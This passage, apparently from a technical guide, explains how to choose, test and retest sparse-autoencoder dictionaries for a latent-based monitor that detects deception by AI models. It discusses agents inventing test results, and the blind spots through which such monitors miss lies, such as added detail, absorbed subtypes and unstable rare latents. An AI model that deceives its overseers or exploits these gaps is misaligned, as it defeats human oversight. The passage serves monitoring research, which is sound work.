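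Other designs let the number of active latents vary. *AdaptiveK* (2025) estimates how complex a text is and allows more latents for complex ones, and *SoftSAE* (2026) learns the number for each input. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs have no fixed limit on how many latents can be active. Most of the SAEs in the adjective study had no such limit either, so it can't explain their losses.

### Testing a tripwire on detailed prompts

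A tripwire latent that catches short, plain lies may miss the same lies in a detailed report. This is an inference from Bolik and colleagues' results, because they didn't study deception. The lost-latent rate doesn't estimate how often such misses would happen. They could be rarer, because the rate counts weak and strong latents equally, while a builder would normally choose one that fires strongly. A long lie also gives the monitor more tokens on which to fire. But misses could also be more common, because real prompts add far more than five adjectives, and a tripwire with a high threshold can miss a lie even when its latent only weakens.

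A builder can test this by writing each lie in a plain version and in versions with increasing amounts of harmless detail, such as names, dates and a formal tone. Each version also needs an honest counterpart with the same details, to show whether the details set off the alarm. The builder can then report recall for each level of detail.

Using the same lies in both versions makes even a modest test informative. Suppose that, out of 100 lies, the monitor catches 15 only in the plain version and 2 only in the detailed one. If detail made no difference, each of these 17 lies would be equally likely to be caught only in the plain version or only in the detailed one, and the chance of 15 or more being caught only in the plain version would be about 0.1%.

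## Choosing the size, sparsity and training run of the dictionary

A monitor's gaps depend partly on the dictionary it uses. People who train an SAE choose its width, L0 and training text, and the random starting weights also affect which latents it learns. Those who use public SAEs still have to choose a width and L0, because collections such as Gemma Scope offer several of each for the same layer.

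### Which concepts get a latent

Even very wide dictionaries lack latents for many things that the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their dictionary of 34 million. To see what decides this, they took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurs in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The more often a name occurred, the more likely it was to have a latent. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by its number of live latents, which gives roughly these figures:

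| Width | Dead latents | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

The widest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the narrowest, but it has latents for concepts only about 11 times as rare, because most of its latents are dead. If rarity keeps scaling with the number of live latents, a dictionary would need about a billion of them to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

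A dictionary can represent a concept that has no latent of its own as a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together identify New York City. A monitor that reads latents one at a time would miss such a combination.

Leo Gao and colleagues scaled SAEs to GPT-4 in the same year, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Both teams found that the training loss falls predictably, roughly as a power law, as SAEs get larger. That helps in planning a training run, but the loss is a poor guide for a monitor, because one rare concept barely affects the average.

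Lying is a common topic in web text, so even a modest dictionary should have latents for it. An AI agent inventing a test result is a much rarer topic. If it came up once in 100 million tokens, then under the rule, the dictionary would need about 100 million live latents. Adding agent transcripts to the training text would probably take less compute than training a dictionary that large. If transcripts made up 1% of the text and contained an invented result every 10,000 tokens, the topic would come up once in a million tokens, and a million live latents might be enough. Templeton and colleagues established the rule for concepts with one-word names, so these numbers may not carry over exactly, but it still seems safe to expect that a smaller dictionary can capture a concept when it is more common in the training text.

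### What a wider dictionary adds

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) studies what the extra latents in a wider dictionary do. Its method, stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checks how the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE had missed that information, and the paper calls the latent novel. If it gets worse, the combined SAE now represents the same thing twice. The paper calls such a latent a reconstruction latent, and it can replace similar latents in the smaller SAE.

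Trying every combination would take too long, so the shortcut is to count a latent as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below some threshold with every direction in the smaller dictionary. The chosen threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, so a threshold that suits one model's SAEs may not suit another's.

A wider dictionary captures new information. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary for GPT-2 Small, 657 had no close match in a smaller dictionary of 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On text that activated it, the reconstruction error rose by 0.59 in the smaller dictionary and by 0.29 in the larger one.

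A larger dictionary also adds latents that combine existing features, since some reconstruction latents resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents fires two of them on a blue square. A dictionary with nine can give each combination its own latent and fire only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty. A monitor for "blue" then has to read three latents instead of one.

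A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also learn latents for combinations of features, even when neither feature implies the other, as absorption requires. The toy model of absorption didn't show this because its SAE had four latents for four features, which left none for combinations. A wide dictionary has many spare latents, so it could plausibly replace a general deception latent with separate ones for deceptive emails, deceptive adverts and so on.

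Leask and colleagues found that many latents can be broken down further. They trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 decoder directions of an existing one. It used about four latents for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

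A builder could use the meta-SAE from Leask and colleagues to look for a part that represents deception and list every latent that contains it. They didn't test that use, and the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the list would probably be incomplete. They advise trying several widths and keeping the one that works best for the task.

### Where extra width can go to waste

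Some concepts form a curve instead of a single direction. The activations for the days of the week, for example, form a cycle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points around a circle. Dividing the circle into shorter and shorter arcs, each with its own latent, kept lowering the loss until there were dozens of latents. A wide dictionary might use its latents this way instead of for rare concepts.

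Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of sharing out N latents. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and causes a loss L(nᵢ) when it has nᵢ latents, the best allocation minimises

p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + …, where n₁ + n₂ + … = N

For features without any curved structure, a second latent is useless, so the N most frequent features get one each. For curved families, the team assumes that L falls as n^(−β), and that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)). The number of features with at least one latent then grows in proportion to

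- N, if β is greater than α
- N^((1+β)/(1+α)), if β is less than α

When β is small, adding another latent to a common family reduces the loss more than giving a rare concept its first latent. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the number of features found grows as width to the power 0.7, so ten times the width finds only five times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features, even though only the most common feature was curved.

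Real SAEs may well avoid this. The β of about 0.05 was measured on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied, as it would if a concept could be present more or less strongly, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. Gemma Scope SAEs also showed little sign of crowding. A few latents had a near-duplicate, but in the one SAE that was checked, the duplicates were dead. The paper leaves the question open, but this evidence suggests that, for someone building an SAE, curved families are a minor concern and dead latents are a more certain problem.

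In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) studied dead latents on artificial data with 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions. When the directions shared a large common component, over 95% of a TopK SAE's latents died at typical sparsity levels. They trained without any of the usual methods for reviving dead latents, so the figure probably overstates the problem in practice. Even so, anyone comparing dictionaries should count the live latents in each one rather than rely on its stated width.

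### How sparse the dictionary should be

The best evidence on L0 comes from the first-letter task. In the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues picked the latent closest to the "starts with" probe for each letter. These latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. Average F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though no SAE matched the linear probe. The team warns against inferring an optimal L0 from these results, because the pattern varied by letter.

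A tripwire mainly has to avoid misses, which favours a higher L0 than the one with the best F1. Excess firing is also easier to correct later than a miss. Raising a latent's threshold can remove many of its weak activations, which tend to be less accurate, but no threshold can recover a true case on which the latent outputs zero.

Absorption also favors a higher L0, since the absorption rate on this task rose as SAEs became sparser. The rate also rose with width, so a dictionary wide enough to give a rare concept its own latent can have gaps in what its general latents detect. A builder who needs a wide dictionary therefore has more reason to choose a high L0.

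In a TopK SAE, though, a high L0 has a cost of its own. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that fires on a text still fires on a paraphrase of it. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three widths and three values of k, the number of latents that TopK keeps. These are the averages for rare latents:

| Choice | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
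|---|---|---|---|
| k: 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width: 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Dictionary width made almost no difference, but with k at 128, a rare latent fired on only about half of the paraphrases. Reconstruction improved as k increased, so anyone choosing k by reconstruction alone would pick the least reliable setting.

Latents stop firing on a paraphrase mainly because of rank interference. A large k makes this worse because more latents score barely above the cutoff for firing. Among the latents closest to the cutoff, 94% stopped firing on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. A builder can therefore check a candidate latent by measuring how far above the cutoff it scores on true cases.

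These numbers apply only partly to a deception monitor. Some rare latents respond to particular words and should stop firing when a paraphrase removes those words. Also, "rare" here means firing on 0.5% to 5% of activations, far more often than a latent for deceptive acts would fire. Huang and colleagues excluded rarer latents from these averages because they had too little data. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, since the Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU instead of TopK. Together they suggest that a builder who wants a high L0 should be wary of using TopK to get it.

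### Training the same dictionary twice

To compare two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights, one first has to match their latents, because the order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) sets out three measures of agreement, which can give quite different impressions of the same pair:

- **Mean max cosine:** for each latent, take its highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the other dictionary, then average.
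- **Fraction paired:** the share of latents for which that highest similarity is above 0.7.
- **Shared features:** the share for which the best one-to-one matching by encoder and the best one by decoder choose the same partner, with both similarities above 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the strictest of these. Two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their latents, even though they were trained on the same data in the same order. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs increased the share of latents with a counterpart, but slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

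Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words, often in foreign-language text. Overlap fell with a wider dictionary or a larger k, and rose with longer training.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured seed stability for individual latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. This share, called the reappearance rate, estimates the latent's seed stability. The average was about 75%. They call a latent stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

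The design of the SAE mattered a good deal. These are results for the same layer and width:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The old ReLU design is by far the most stable, but it reconstructs the activations less well. This ranking may not hold elsewhere. On a vision model, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports a consistency score between seeds of 0.90 for TopK and 0.79 for ReLU, at an L0 of about 30. Matryoshka SAEs scored lowest of the standard designs there, at 0.67, so a builder who chooses one to reduce absorption should also check its stability.

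### How much instability matters for a monitor

Much of the difference between the shared fraction of 30% and the reappearance rate of 0.75 probably comes from the set-ups. Paulo and Belrose required the encoders to match as well as the decoders, and their 30% comes from a larger model and a dictionary eight times as wide.

The latents that vanish may mostly be ones nobody would build a monitor on, which would be reassuring. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens on average against 0.44%, and tend to respond to surface forms. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32% respectively. Removing unstable latents also did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions. The effect was much smaller than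 that of removing stable latents, even though the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for their rarer firing.

The unstable latents jointly spanned a similar space from one SAE to the next, so they aren't simply noise either. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The SAEs recovered the plane but divided it up differently from run to run.

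This is less reassuring for a monitor than it sounds. The unstable latents span a space with an effective size of about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, so knowing that a deception direction lies somewhere in that space hardly narrows the search. The averages also describe only typical unstable latents. A latent for one rare kind of lie would seldom fire, so it would resemble the unstable group more than a general deception latent would.

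A latent can score high on stability and still fail to fire on cases it should cover. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, and absorption can leave a general latent's decoder unchanged. Two SAEs could each have a deception latent with exactly the same decoder direction, one silent on phishing emails and the other on Ponzi schemes, and the measure would count them as a perfect match. The latent could also be silent on phishing in every training run, since training may reproduce a stable latent's gaps as reliably as the latent itself.

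Comparing when latents fire avoids part of this problem. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) correlated the activations of matched latents across three seeds on a small Pythia model. The median correlation for stable latents was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the matches are clearly real. But one latent in a matched pair could still miss some of the cases the other catches. If two latents fire at the same strength, except that one is silent on a share m of the other's rare firings, their correlation is about √(1 − m). One latent could therefore miss 19% of the other's cases at a correlation of 0.90, and a latent that missed a 5% subtype would still have a correlation of 0.97.

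The researchers' main finding was that six simple statistics from a single training run predicted which latents would be stable, with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. Using these statistics could save a builder some money. The best single predictor was crowding, which is a latent's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents reappeared more often than isolated ones, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The latents most likely to survive retraining may therefore be those with close neighbours, so a builder who picks one should also look for similar latents.

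The prediction rule also worked on larger Pythia models, and on GPT-2 once the statistics were rescaled, though less well. The rule does not help if the SAE is poor. At k = 256, only 21% of latents fired at least 100 times on the test text, and only 3% of the dictionary was stable.

Stability is perhaps most useful for checking labels. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Some latents still got high scores for their automatic descriptions, but very few were stable. A deception latent that doesn't reappear in other training runs is therefore suspect, even if its label looks good.

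### How much training text is enough

Reconstruction is also misleading as a sign that training can stop. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with ones trained on 500 million. By 25 million, reconstruction was generally very close to that of the full run. The latents were not. For Gemma-2-2B, they measured the share that met the strict definition of a shared feature:

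| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

These figures measure agreement with one longer run, which doesn't guarantee agreement with the model's own features. They also don't measure stability across seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the features have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. Agreement might be even lower with different seeds.

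Training on more text didn't reliably reduce absorption, and the runs with less text often scored better on it. More text doesn't eliminate instability either. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up, the share of unstable latents fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

The study's results also suggest that moving a monitor to a new dictionary by taking the closest match is risky. For 67% of the latents in the 5-million-token BatchTopK SAE, the encoder and decoder had the same closest match in the full run, but only 2% were similar enough to count as shared. In one example from the ReLU SAEs, a latent for medical topics such as cancer was matched with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6.

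### Choosing a dictionary

None of these studies built a deception monitor and then rebuilt it on another dictionary, so a builder has to run that comparison. The results above suggest doing it in this order:

1. Fix the target and the acceptable false alarm rate. Split the labelled cases into a selection set and a test set, with every known subtype in both.
2. Check that the SAE's training text contains the kind of conversation that the monitor will see. If it contains no agent transcripts, train on text that does before paying for more width.
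3. Gather candidates with at least two widths and several L0 values, and count the live latents in each. Include a design without a fixed number of active latents.
4. In each candidate, repeat the whole search for relevant latents and set the thresholds so that the combined alarm meets the false alarm rate. Compare recall for each subtype on the selection set.
5. Retrain the best candidate from several random starts and repeat the search each time. Report the lowest recall as well as the average.
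6. Run the chosen monitor once on the test set.

If two dictionaries catch about the same share of every subtype, the narrower one is usually better. It tends to have less absorption and more stable latents, and a smaller family means fewer chances of a false alarm. But a dictionary that is too narrow risks hedging, so step 4 should also include the matched pairs for fiction, secrecy and other companions.

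The separate test set matters because choosing the dictionary with the highest score on the selection set tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose 20 dictionaries all have a true recall of 80% and the selection set has 200 deceptive cases. Each measured recall has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would appear to have a recall of about 85%. The dictionaries are scored on the same cases, so the inflation would be smaller, but a builder can't tell by how much without fresh data.

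Step 5 tests the stability of the whole monitor rather than of each latent. If 20 latents each reappear in 95% of runs, independently of one another, all 20 will reappear in only 36% of runs. The missing latents do no harm if others fill the gaps, but only a new search followed by a recall test will show whether they do. If a monitor depends on one latent, five extra runs help show how reliably that latent reappears. A latent with a reappearance rate of 95% has a 77% chance of appearing in all five, compared with 3% for a latent with a rate of 50%.

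Public collections of SAEs cannot always replace these runs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Agreement between two of them may therefore overstate how reliably a latent would reappear with a different seed.

### Retesting a monitor when the dictionary changes

A builder doesn't have to replace a working SAE as long as the language model stays the same. Retraining becomes a practical problem when the model changes or a better SAE becomes available, and the old monitor's labelled cases are then more useful than its latents.

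1. If the language model is unchanged, run the old and new SAEs on the same activations. Look for new latents whose activations correlate with the old ones, and treat them as candidates only. If the model is new, its directions need not line up with the old model's, so start the search again from the labelled cases.
2. Set new thresholds on fresh harmless conversations. Latents in different SAEs can fire on different scales, so an old threshold may be far too high or too low.
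3. Repeat the tests for each subtype, the matched pairs and the versions with added detail. List every case that the old monitor caught and the new one misses.
4. Sort those losses by subtype. Scattered losses may be chance, but several of the same kind suggest a new gap, and a few newly written cases of that kind can settle it.
5. Where both monitors can run on the same model, keep the old one on until the new one has passed.

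The list in step 3 matters more than overall recall, which can stay the same even when the new monitor misses different kinds of lies. If the old monitor missed lies by omission and the new one misses invented test results, both might catch 95% of the lies in a test set. A separate safeguard added to catch omissions would then not cover the invented results that the new monitor misses.

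## Measuring overlap between latents and what the metrics miss

A builder has to decide whether two latents match when moving a monitor to a new dictionary or looking for the rest of a split concept. Researchers measure overlap to decide this, and many also report average overlap as a sign of a dictionary's quality. These measures compare latents with each other, not with the cases a monitor has to catch, which limits how much they can show about what the monitor misses.

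### Four measures of overlap

In the formulas below, fᵢ is the activation of latent i on a token, dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction scaled to length 1, and E is the average over a set of texts.

| Measure | Formula for latents i and j | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | dᵢ · dⱼ | −1 to 1 |
| Co-activation | E[fᵢfⱼ] / √(E[fᵢ²] E[fⱼ²]) | 0 to 1 |
| Jaccard overlap | tokens on which both fire / tokens on which at least one fires | 0 to 1 |
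| Causal similarity | E[eᵢ · eⱼ] / √(E‖eᵢ‖² E‖eⱼ‖²) | −1 to 1 |

In the last row, eᵢ is the change in the model's output, such as its next-token scores, caused by removing latent i's contribution from the activation.

Decoder cosine needs only the SAE's weights. The other three metrics depend on the text, so a builder should compute them on conversations like those the monitor will run on.

Co-activation gives strong firings much more weight than weak ones. Suppose one latent has activations 3, 1, 0 and 0 on four tokens, and another has 3, 0, 1 and 0. Their co-activation is 9/10 = 0.90, but their Jaccard overlap is only 1/3. If both serve as monitors with a threshold of 0.5, they disagree on two of the three tokens where either fires.

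Co-activation can also be high by chance. If two unrelated latents each fire at a constant strength on a share p of tokens, their co-activation is p. This value is negligible for rare latents, but two that each fire on 90% of tokens would score 0.90.

### Same direction, different firing

Decoder cosine and co-activation can disagree completely. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova and colleagues, November 2026) proves this with two small examples in which the SAE reconstructs every activation exactly.

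In the first example, the model represents one concept along a single direction, with varying strength. One latent fires when the strength is at most 2 and another when it is above 2. They have the same decoder direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, but they never fire together, so their co-activation is 0. If the concept were deception, a monitor on the first latent would detect mild cases and miss strong ones.

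In the second case, two directions at right angles always occur together at the same strength, and each has its own latent. The decoder cosine is 0 and the co-activation is 1. A monitor would raise the same alarms using either latent.

Causal similarity is tied to co-activation. If the output responds linearly to changes in the activation, through a fixed matrix J, then

causal similarity = co-activation × cos(Jdᵢ, Jdⱼ)

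A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the size of the causal similarity can't exceed the co-activation. If the co-activation is 0.5, for example, the size of the causal similarity is at most 0.5, however alike the two effects are. Suvorikova and colleagues derive a similar bound for real models, which aren't linear, with an error term that depends on how sharply the output curves and how strongly the latents fire.

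Causal similarity is useless for finding absorption because removing an inactive latent changes nothing. Two latents that never fire together therefore have a causal similarity of exactly zero in any model, linear or not. The "starts with S" and "short" latents would score zero wherever only one of them fires, even though the model uses both to work out the first letter.

Decoder cosine doesn't reliably predict how latents affect the output either. Two decoder directions can have a cosine of 0.98 and still push the output in opposite ways if later layers respond only to the small part in which the directions differ.

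### Comparing whole dictionaries with a transport plan

Matching each latent to its nearest counterpart works badly when one latent corresponds to several. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to rearrange one set of weights into another. It takes four steps:

1. Give each latent a weight equal to its energy, which is the average of its squared activation. Divide by the total, so that the weights in each dictionary add up to 1.
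2. Set the cost of moving weight from latent i in one dictionary to latent j in the other at 2 × (1 − co-activation). The cost is 0 if the two always fire in proportion and 2 if they never fire together.
3. Find the plan with the lowest total cost that moves all the weight out of the first dictionary and gives each latent in the second exactly its own weight. A small penalty spreads the plan out, which makes it unique and easier to compute.
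4. Read off the results. The total cost measures how much the dictionaries differ, and the share of a latent's weight that goes to each counterpart shows how its role is divided.

Suppose that the first dictionary has one deception latent and the second splits it into two, with the same decoder direction. One child has 75% of the parent's energy and the other has 25%. A child's co-activation with the parent is the square root of its share:

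| Child | Share of energy | Co-activation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | √0.75 ≈ 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Second | 25% | √0.25 = 0.50 | 1.00 |

The plan must send 75% of the parent's weight to the first child and 25% to the second, so the total cost is 0.75 × 0.27 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.45.

These shares measure energy, which can differ from recall. Suppose the parent fires at strength 3 on a quarter of deceptive replies and at strength 1 on the rest, and that the first child takes over the strong cases and the second child the weak ones. Energy grows with the square of strength, so the first child has 75% of the energy but only 25% of the cases. A builder who chose the child with the higher co-activation would get a monitor with a third of the other child's recall.

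For absorption, suppose that the first dictionary has separate latents for deception and for phishing emails. The second has a deception latent that is silent on phishing and a merged latent that carries both features there. If phishing accounts for a fifth of the general latent's energy, and the two features keep a fixed ratio of strengths in phishing emails, the co-activations are:

| | Deception latent with the gap | Merged latent |
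|---|---|---|
| Intact deception latent | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |
| Phishing latent | 0 | 1 |

The costs are 0.21 and 1.11 in the first row and 2 and 0 in the second. The lowest-cost plan moves 80% of the intact latent's weight to the latent with the gap and 20%, the absorbed share, to the merged latent. Decoder cosine can't show this share.

A split could also produce an 80/20 division. We can tell a split from a merge by checking where the receiving latent gets its weight. In a split, the child gets all of its weight from the parent, whereas the merged latent gets half from deception and half from phishing if the two are equally strong in phishing emails.

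This reading is exact only when these four latents are considered alone, with no spreading penalty. In a full dictionary, the plan could assign the same weight to thousands of other latents. The method also needs a second dictionary without the gap, because if both SAEs absorbed phishing in the same way, the plan would match their deception latents at almost no transport cost.

### Results on four language models

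Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Their main test used TinyStories-1M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, and five TopK SAEs with 64 latents each. The amount of overlap depended heavily on the measure. About 1% of latents had a counterpart in another SAE with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, while about 30% had one with a co-activation of at least 0.7. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, since 16 of the 64 latents fire on every token.

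The SAEs differed slightly more on stories about families than on stories about animals. The average transport cost was 1.054 on the family stories and 1.028 on the animal stories, and when the team trained 20 SAEs, the cost was higher on the family stories for all 190 pairs. Because of the spreading penalty, even comparing an SAE with itself at the same setting gave a cost of about 0.38 rather than zero.

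The other three models were TinyStories-33M, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, with SAEs of 3,072 and 6,144 latents. In these models, the difference between the two topics ranged from −2.3% to +2.1%, and with ten seeds at the smaller width it was indistinguishable from zero in every model. The finding about families and animals therefore doesn't generalise, but it shows that agreement between the same two dictionaries can change with the text.

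The results on energy matter more for a monitor. In these three models, 2 to 16 latents had half of a dictionary's energy on neutral text. They fired in most documents, often on punctuation and common function words. The lowest-energy latents, which together had 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement between SAEs. A latent for a rare kind of lie would almost certainly be in this group, where dictionaries agree least and one latent barely affects the total.

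Rare cases also undermine the method's confidence intervals. In a simulation, one document in 200 was of a type that strongly affected the result. Of 200 samples with 64 documents each, 145 contained no such document, and the 95% interval missed the true value in all 145. Deceptive conversations are likely to be rarer than one in 200, so a builder should compute overlap on a sample that contains many of them.

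### Scores for a whole dictionary

Papers on new SAE designs often report a single overlap score, usually the composition score. *Tree SAE* computes it by finding each latent's highest decoder cosine similarity with any other latent in the dictionary, then averaging these values. A high score suggests that several latents carry the same information. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training method that favours consistent latents, reports a lower composition score and less absorption than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

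Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosine over all pairs instead. In their toy models, this average was lowest when the SAE's L0 matched the true number of active features. A wrong L0 makes latents mix features, which makes the latents more alike, so the average can help detect mixed latents. However, duplicates barely change it. A dictionary with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, so a thousand pairs of exact duplicates would raise the average by less than 0.00001. The composition score would rise by about 0.09 if each of those 2,000 latents would otherwise have had a highest cosine of 0.3.

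Such a score can mislead when the dictionaries have different designs. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs whose decoder vectors have only a few non-zero numbers. If such a vector has 16 non-zero numbers out of 768, its cosine with a vector spread evenly over all 768 can't exceed √(16/768) ≈ 0.14, even if both represent the same feature. Comparing when the latents fire avoids this problem.

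Averages also treat every latent equally. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured dominance, a latent's share of the total activation on a token. Across hundreds of SAEs, the ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation, and over 30% in some SAEs. The most dominant latents were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest, which an unweighted average hides. Zhang and Wang want evaluations to give these latents more weight. That makes sense for explaining what a model usually does, but a monitor for rare lies depends on latents with very little dominance, so its builder has to examine those individually.

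Low overlap may not benefit a monitor. Latents with close neighbours were the most likely to reappear after retraining, and a second latent is useful when it detects what the first one misses.

### How reliable the benchmark scores are

Many builders will choose an SAE by its scores on SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite. Chanin's May 2026 audit tested six SAEBench metrics by rerunning them on the same SAE, tracking them during training, and comparing them with the ground truth on artificial data.

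Two metrics did badly. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession and checks that the probes for other professions lose less accuracy. Both scores depend on how many latents are removed.

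With 50 latents removed, TPP averaged 0.094 on a Gemma Scope SAE, but two single runs had to differ by 0.083 before the difference could be distinguished from noise. When 50 or more latents were removed, scores on both metrics also got worse with training for all four SAEs in the main comparison, so a barely trained SAE would have scored better than a finished one.

For the third test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations and calculated the rank correlation between each metric and how closely the decoder directions matched the true ones:

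| Metric | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-sparse probing (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores. Even with 10 removed, a perfect dictionary built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Probing accuracy tracked quality much better, though at k = 16 it was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, which makes it hard to tell good ones from mediocre ones.

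Similar SAEs were hard to tell apart with any metric. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of the 34 scores distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best for each seed.

As a control, Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder vectors, so that each latent kept its firing pattern but got another latent's direction. Probing accuracy barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and the score for automatic labels stayed at 0.790. Chanin counts this as a blind spot in the metrics, which it is for anyone who wants to steer a model. A monitor only reads when latents fire, so the shuffled SAE would work equally well for monitoring. But searching it for latents whose decoder directions resemble a deception probe would return latents unrelated to deception.

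An SAE can score fairly well without having learned much. One with random weights, tuned to about the same L0, reached a probing accuracy of 0.744.

The audit left out the absorption score, and nobody appears to have put that score through the same three tests. A builder who compares two SAEs on absorption should therefore repeat the measurement with several seeds.

### Checking recall when the true features are known

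Artificial data can be used to test directly how well a latent's overlap with a true feature predicts its recall. *SynthSAEBench* scores each latent as a detector for the true feature with the most similar direction, counting any activation above zero as firing.

Suppose a feature is present in 1,000 samples and its latent fires on 850 of them. Because the data record every feature in every sample, we can sort the 150 misses by which other features were present. If 140 of them share a more specific feature, the cause is probably absorption. If the misses are spread evenly across the other features, the latent may be missing weak cases.

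The benchmark's standard test uses SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of true features, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. As L0 increased, recall rose and precision fell, as in the first-letter tests on Gemma. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the same activations reached an F1 of 0.974, with a recall of 0.968. The data were built so that every feature is a linear direction, so the model's way of representing concepts can't explain why the SAEs scored lower than the probes.

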